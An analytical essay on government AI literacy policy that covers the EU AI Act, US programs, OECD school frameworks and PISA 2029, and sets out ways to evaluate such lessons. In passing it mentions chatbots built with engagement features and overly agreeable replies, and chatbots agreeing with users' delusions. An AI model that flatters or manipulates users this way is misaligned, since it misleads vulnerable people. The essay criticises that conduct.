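Governments promote AI literacy for several reasons. Four aims recur in the main programs: getting more people to use AI, improving their judgment about it, protecting them from harm, and helping citizens decide how society should use it. A program that serves one aim can work against another. For example, a course that teaches people when to reject a chatbot's advice may improve their judgment but lead them to use AI less.

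### The main programs

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Its original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, covered organizations that supply AI systems or use them in their work. These organizations had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated the systems on their behalf. A hospital with image-reading software, for example, had to consider what its radiologists already knew and which patients they would use the software on.

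The EU softened this duty in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, organizations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers said they made the change because a strict duty didn't suit every organization and burdened smaller firms in particular. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises the Commission and member states, must recommend common objectives.

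In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman describes the new duty as an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary one. Employers must still act, but they could presumably comply by running suitable training even if employees learned little from it.

*Recital 20* of the AI Act, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the aims of AI literacy, which include getting the greatest benefit from AI, protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and enabling "democratic control". Lawmakers also wanted people to understand how decisions made with AI's help would affect them. But Article 4 requires training only for those who operate AI systems. A bank, for example, has to train the loan officer who uses a scoring program but not the applicant whose loan depends on the score.

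American policy puts more weight on jobs and economic competition. The White House's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), an executive order signed in April, made it national policy to promote AI literacy in order to develop "an AI-ready workforce and the next generation of American AI innovators". It created a task force and a student competition. It also directed federal agencies to support teacher training and apprenticeships, and to seek partners, including AI companies, to develop online lessons for schools. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025), lists maintaining America's "global dominance" in AI as a goal.

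In February 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued a voluntary framework for training workers in AI. It covers how AI works, what people use it for, and how to direct it, check its output and use it responsibly. The department suggests that workers start by trying AI on routine tasks, such as drafting emails, and comparing the results with those of their usual methods.

The European Commission and OECD's school framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), gives more attention to deciding against AI. The final version came out in June. Pupils learn to judge whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces, and whether a task suits AI at all. In one suggested activity, a teacher names everyday tasks, and pupils choose a corner of the classroom to show whether they would leave each one to AI, a person or both. They then defend their choices. In an announcement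 with the same title, Rowe (2026) writes that refusing to use AI can be a responsible and informed choice.

The OECD also plans to test AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international assessment of 15-year-olds. Students will work in simulated online environments with social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students' Media and AI Literacy*. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what the test will cover. Students will have to find and evaluate information, create content, collaborate, and act ethically. For example, a student at the intermediate level of the ethics scale can weigh saving time against cheating when deciding whether to use AI.

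### Four aims and the evidence for them

| Aim | Prominent in | A supporting result | A result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise adoption | US order, Labor Department framework | People use AI for more useful tasks after a lesson | Use stays the same or falls |
| Improve judgment | School framework, Labor Department framework | People accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones | People become more accepting, or more suspicious, of both |
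| Protect people | AI Act, PISA draft | Fewer people fall for scams, manipulation or bad advice | People feel safer but are as easy to mislead |
| Enable democratic choice | AI Act, school framework | People understand the options better and can defend their views | People only move toward the views of whoever wrote the lesson |

The White House assumes in the executive order that early lessons will demystify AI and make children curious about it. That is close to the knowledge-deficit model, in which understanding a technology leads people to support it. But Tully and colleagues found that people who saw AI as less magical also wanted it less. Their results are correlational, and a child could be curious about a machine without finding it magical. Still, the results give policymakers reason to doubt that demystifying AI will make children more enthusiastic about it.

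Practical help may do more for adoption than an explanation of how AI works. In the Italian survey by Savoldi and colleagues, about 28% of people who didn't use chatbots lacked the knowledge or ability and said that help would make them more likely to start. Many American non-users lack interest, and a lesson on machine learning may not change that.

Adoption is also a poor measure of benefit. Germany's telecommunications and energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells organizations in *AI literacy* that they need well-trained staff to make full use of AI's "undisputed potential". Good training might achieve this by getting staff to stop using AI for tasks it does badly, so that they use it for fewer tasks overall.

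The evidence on whether AI lessons improve judgment is mixed. Some short lessons have reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, while the Estonian one made students reject more right answers. Skill in the subject has a better record than general knowledge of AI, and some programs take this into account. The U.S. Department of Labor recommends teaching AI through the tasks of a worker's occupation. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues write that students can't be expected to think critically about media and AI unless they read fluently and have a solid grounding in science and mathematics. A school with one spare hour a week might do more to help pupils spot mistakes in an AI system's chemistry answers by teaching them chemistry than by teaching them about AI.

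Parts of the school framework could encourage under-reliance. Its goals include teaching the youngest learners that AI lacks "authentic context or understanding", and having older ones explain AI systems without attributing human traits to them. These lessons may discourage pupils from treating a chatbot as a friend, but a pupil who took them to mean that AI can't solve hard problems would badly underestimate current systems.

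Lessons seem most likely to protect people when they explain a particular tactic, as Orchinik and Rand's warning about one-sided argument did. The OECD and European Union suggest a similar exercise, in which older pupils look through chatbot screenshots for features meant to keep people engaged, such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies. Researchers could easily test whether pupils who do the exercise are harder to manipulate.

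Knowledge offers less protection to people who can't choose whether AI is used on them. A loan applicant who understands scoring software still can't stop it from making a mistake. Knowing that the bank used such software might help the applicant challenge the decision, but only if the bank disclosed this and had a way to correct errors.

Democratic choice is the hardest aim to test, because informed people can reasonably want different things. American AI experts were much more hopeful about AI than the public, but a similar share of both groups worried that regulation would be too weak. A course therefore shouldn't be judged by whether it raises or lowers support for regulation. A better test would be whether people can explain the arguments on both sides and know who makes the decisions.

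Who teaches AI literacy matters too, because lessons on the same facts can leave people with different beliefs, as Chen and colleagues found with their videos. In the United States, AI companies may have a large say in how to present AI to children and workers. The Labor Department plans to work with companies that have pledged free AI education resources. These companies know their products well, but they have more reason to teach people how to use those products than when to do without them. A group campaigning against AI would have the opposite bias.

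### When lessons reduce demand

If people who know more about AI want it less, a successful literacy program could reduce demand for AI. A government that had promised to raise adoption might see this as failure, and a company might lose interest in paying for the program.

Overall demand for AI seems unlikely to collapse. Tully and colleagues found weak to moderate correlations among individuals, and better-informed people were more enthusiastic about AI for some tasks. If people acted on the intentions they reported in the Australian trial by Ayre and colleagues, they would stop asking ChatGPT some health questions, but mostly ones it was less suited to answer.

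Using AI less is often the right outcome where it does badly, but that depends on what people do instead. Someone with chest pain is probably better off calling a doctor than asking a chatbot, but someone who can't afford a doctor and asks nobody may be worse off, even if the chatbot is often wrong. Lower demand has a downside where AI does well. In the 2024 trial of doctors working through written cases, the language model alone did much better than the doctors, so a course that made them warier of it would probably have made their diagnoses worse.

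The tasks AI does well also change over time. A warning that was accurate in 2024 may discourage people from using AI for something it does reliably in 2026. The U.S. Department of Labor advises trainers to build courses from replaceable units because new capabilities emerge every few months. Updating is easier for an online course than for a national curriculum, and harder still for an international test whose results must be comparable over time.

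People may also decline to use AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A pupil who likes writing poems has a good reason to write them without help, however good a chatbot's poems are. Learning more about AI might not change that pupil's decision, and AI literacy lessons don't need to change it.

### Who should prevent AI's mistakes

Some critics think that AI literacy programs make users responsible for problems that developers cause. In the letter *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, Jutla makes this argument about people who come to see chatbots as superhuman or godlike. Jutla writes that developers encourage this belief through design and marketing, and that they profit from it because someone who treats a chatbot as an oracle will keep using it and pay for a subscription. On this view, education alone can't correct a belief that the product is designed to encourage.

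Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, apply the criticism more widely. One example is ChatGPT's notice to check important information, which leaves verification to users. They accept that users bear some responsibility and that a lawyer who cites invented cases deserves a penalty. But they argue that public debate can cover only so much, so talk about what individuals should do tends to crowd out talk about compensation, product recalls and new laws.

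The cited evidence for crowding out comes from debates about climate change and may not carry over to AI. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to an AI literacy lesson or a different lesson, then asking which rules for developers they support and who should pay when a chatbot causes harm.

The usual answer to these critics is that governments can teach people about chatbots and also require safer ones, just as they have warned smokers about tobacco while restricting how companies sell it. Lessons can also direct attention toward developers. The school framework has pupils examine how companies build AI systems to serve particular interests, and the PISA draft includes the question of who benefits from a message, with AI companies among the possible answers. Article 4 makes organizations, not individual workers, responsible for arranging training, though the amendment has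 weakened that duty.

This answer is less convincing when a program holds workers responsible for mistakes they could not reasonably catch. Under the Labor Department's framework, workers remain responsible for the decisions and outputs they produce with AI. That is fair for an email that anyone can reread before sending, but much harder on someone checking a mammogram. Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A short course is unlikely to prevent such errors, since years of practice did not.

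It would make more sense to give the main duty of preventing a mistake to whoever can do so most reliably. A user knows better than any developer whether a suggested restaurant will suit a vegetarian aunt. The developer is better placed to stop a chatbot from agreeing with someone's delusions, partly because that person may not recognize them as delusions. Training can help users judge restaurant suggestions, but it is a poor substitute for a safer chatbot when a user is delusional.

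### How to evaluate a program

Attendance figures and confidence ratings are easy to collect, but neither measures whether people make better decisions. Media and Learning's *A Vision for Media and AI Literacy in the Digital Age* quotes Jon Roozenbeek, one of the experts behind the PISA draft, as calling "robust empirical evaluations" key to good teaching materials. Evaluations of AI literacy need to separate better judgment from a general liking or dislike of AI.

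One way to do this is to show people a mix of right and wrong AI answers. Let *H* be the share of right answers they accept and *F* the share of wrong ones. The difference, *H* − *F*, measures how well they tell the two apart. The average, (*H* + *F*)/2, measures how readily they accept AI answers overall. The table gives invented results for yes-or-no questions, where anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

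| | Right answers accepted (*H*) | Wrong answers accepted (*F*) | *H* − *F* | Average | Final answers correct if AI is right 50% of the time | Final answers correct if AI is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 70% | 60% | 78% |
| Lesson A | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 55% | 75% | 79.5% |
| Lesson B | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Lesson C | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 85% | 60% | 91.5% |

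Lesson A improves people's judgment, while Lesson B only makes them more suspicious and Lesson C only makes them more enthusiastic. Yet the effects of A and B might look much the same in a survey about trust, because both make people accept fewer answers. In the Estonian experiment, the longer text resembled Lesson B more than Lesson A, because students who read it had both a smaller *H* − *F* and a lower average (56% compared with 68.5%) than those who read the short introduction.

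The last column shows why judgment can't be the only measure. When AI is right 95% of the time, Lesson C produces the most correct answers, even though it taught people nothing about which answers to doubt. Evaluators therefore need to test with AI systems about as accurate as the ones people will use. They should also consider how serious the mistakes are, because accepting one wrong drug dose could outweigh many correct answers about spelling.

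The same calculation can measure how well people decide when to use AI. Researchers could give people a list of tasks and compare the share of suitable tasks they hand to AI with the share of unsuitable ones. They would have to test the tasks on current systems to establish which were suitable, since expert opinion can be out of date. A person who used AI less after the lesson but chose the right tasks more often would count as a success.

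Other aims of AI literacy policy need different measures. To test protection from manipulation, an evaluation should include honest appeals as well as dishonest ones, because someone who refuses every request has become more suspicious without getting better at telling them apart. To detect false confidence, it can ask people to estimate how many questions they got right. To assess whether people are prepared for democratic choice, it can check whether they know how to challenge an automated decision and can describe an opposing view in terms its supporters would accept. Evaluators could also record opinions about AI, but shouldn't score them.

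PISA's designers will need to be careful not to grade scepticism as literacy. In their draft, a student at the highest level of the ethics scale knows how to safeguard privacy and sustainability, and can reflect on AI's limitations and its impact on society. A student who knows how much energy AI uses and considers it worthwhile may be as well informed as one who objects. If graders reward the objection, a later finding that AI-literate students are more sceptical would be partly circular. Downes made the same complaint about the research by Tully and colleagues.

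Claude Couture, Martini and Robertson (2025), in *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push*, argue that the PISA test could make AI literacy a fixture of education before there is enough evidence that schools need it. PISA could provide some of that evidence by measuring what students do in realistic tasks. But it can't show whether AI lessons work, because a country might also score well if its students are good readers or use chatbots at home.

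Governments could test whether lessons work by choosing by lottery which schools introduce them first. Few countries can train all their teachers at once, so some schools will have to wait anyway. Researchers could then compare pupils in the first schools with pupils in schools that start a year later, using tasks like PISA's. A large employer could do the same with its teams when it arranges training under Article 4, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board could recommend this among its common objectives. The Labor Department already advises programs to check whether participants gain practical skills they can apply elsewhere, and a comparison group would make those checks much more informative.

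An evaluation should also compare training with changes to the product. Suppose a bank finds that a two-hour course lowers the share of the software's wrong loan recommendations that staff accept by 10 percentage points, while having the software display its reasons lowers it by 20. If the two cost about the same and staff accept as many right recommendations in both cases, the bank should change the software first.
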